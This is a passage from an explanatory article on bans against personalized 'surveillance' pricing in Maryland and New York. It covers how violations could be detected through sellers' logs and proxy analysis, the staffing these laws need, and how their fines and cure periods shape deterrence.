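No study has yet measured how these bans affect prices. Maryland's ban had been in force for only about two months by early December, and the others differ in what they cover. Researchers could compare large grocers in Maryland with those in neighbouring states, or compare shops just above and just below the 15,000-square-foot threshold. They would need to know what people paid after coupons, because grocers would most likely respond to the act through coupons, which shelf prices don't reflect.

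### What enforcement needs

Buyers can't report violations they can't see, and NYC Food Policy Center's *New York Takes On Surveillance and Dynamic Pricing* reports criticism that New York's existing label rule is hard to enforce for this reason. Neil Saunders, a retail analyst interviewed for Marketplace's *Why bans on surveillance pricing are gaining traction* (2026), doubts that personalized pricing is widespread among mainstream retailers but agrees that shoppers would struggle to detect it.

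Some cases are easy to detect from outside the company. The New York City Council cited a television whose price rose from $499.99 to $599.99 when the customer drove into the shop's car park. One person with a phone can repeat that test. The council also cited a whistleblower from a large ride-hailing company, who said its app charged people more when their phone battery was low. To check this, an outsider would need many phones, matched trips and a good measure of ordinary price changes, whereas the company could look in its own records.

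An investigator with access to a seller's logs could start by collecting, for each price, the data that went into the software, the software version, the price or discount it produced, and the list price at the time. The investigator could then rerun one buyer's record through the software, changing only her browsing history. If the price drops from $44 to $40, her browsing history added $4. Outside auditors can only approximate this comparison with simulated shoppers.

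Logs can also reveal proxies. An investigator could match customers' addresses with census data, as ProPublica did when it examined the Princeton Review's prices, and check whether prices differ between groups after allowing for the cost of serving them. The logs would have to include coupons and the order in which products appeared. Otherwise a seller could shift its personalization to whichever of these the regulator didn't collect.

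Neither Maryland's act nor the One Fair Price Act specifically requires sellers to keep such logs. New York's state bill would let the attorney general write rules to enforce it, which might include a duty to keep records. New York City's bill would give customers a right to ask for data, which would help a little because a business can't answer properly without records. But a single customer can't check whether the answer is true, or compare it with how other customers' data affected their prices.

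Enforcement also takes people with the right skills. Maryland's attorney general asked for one lawyer and one technologist to enforce the state's act, at about $325,000 a year. In its estimate, the Department of Legislative Services assumed only that the office would pay for at least some outside training and expertise, and that it could ask for more staff if many complaints arrived. The number of complaints is a poor guide to how many staff the office needs when customers can't tell that they have something to complain about.

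How well a fine deters sellers depends on how the authorities count violations. Suppose a shop earns an extra 50 cents on each personalized sale. If every such price is a separate violation with a $1,000 fine, the shop loses money even if New York City catches only one in a thousand, because the expected fine is $1 per sale. If the city counts the whole scheme as a single violation, the shop recovers the fine after 2,000 sales. The One Fair Price Act sets higher maximum penalties, $5,000 for a first violation and $20,000 for each later one, and requires courts to order compensation for customers where appropriate.

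Maryland's act allows fines of up to $10,000 per violation and $25,000 for a repeat, but sellers can avoid them easily. The attorney general must first send a notice and may not take action if the seller fixes the problem within 45 days. Customers can't sue under the act. A grocer that had earned an extra 50 cents on each of 100,000 sales could stop when the notice arrived and might be able to keep the $50,000, because the act does not specify that fixing the problem includes returning the money. New York City's bill gives small businesses a similar second chance, but only once and only if they refund their customers in full.
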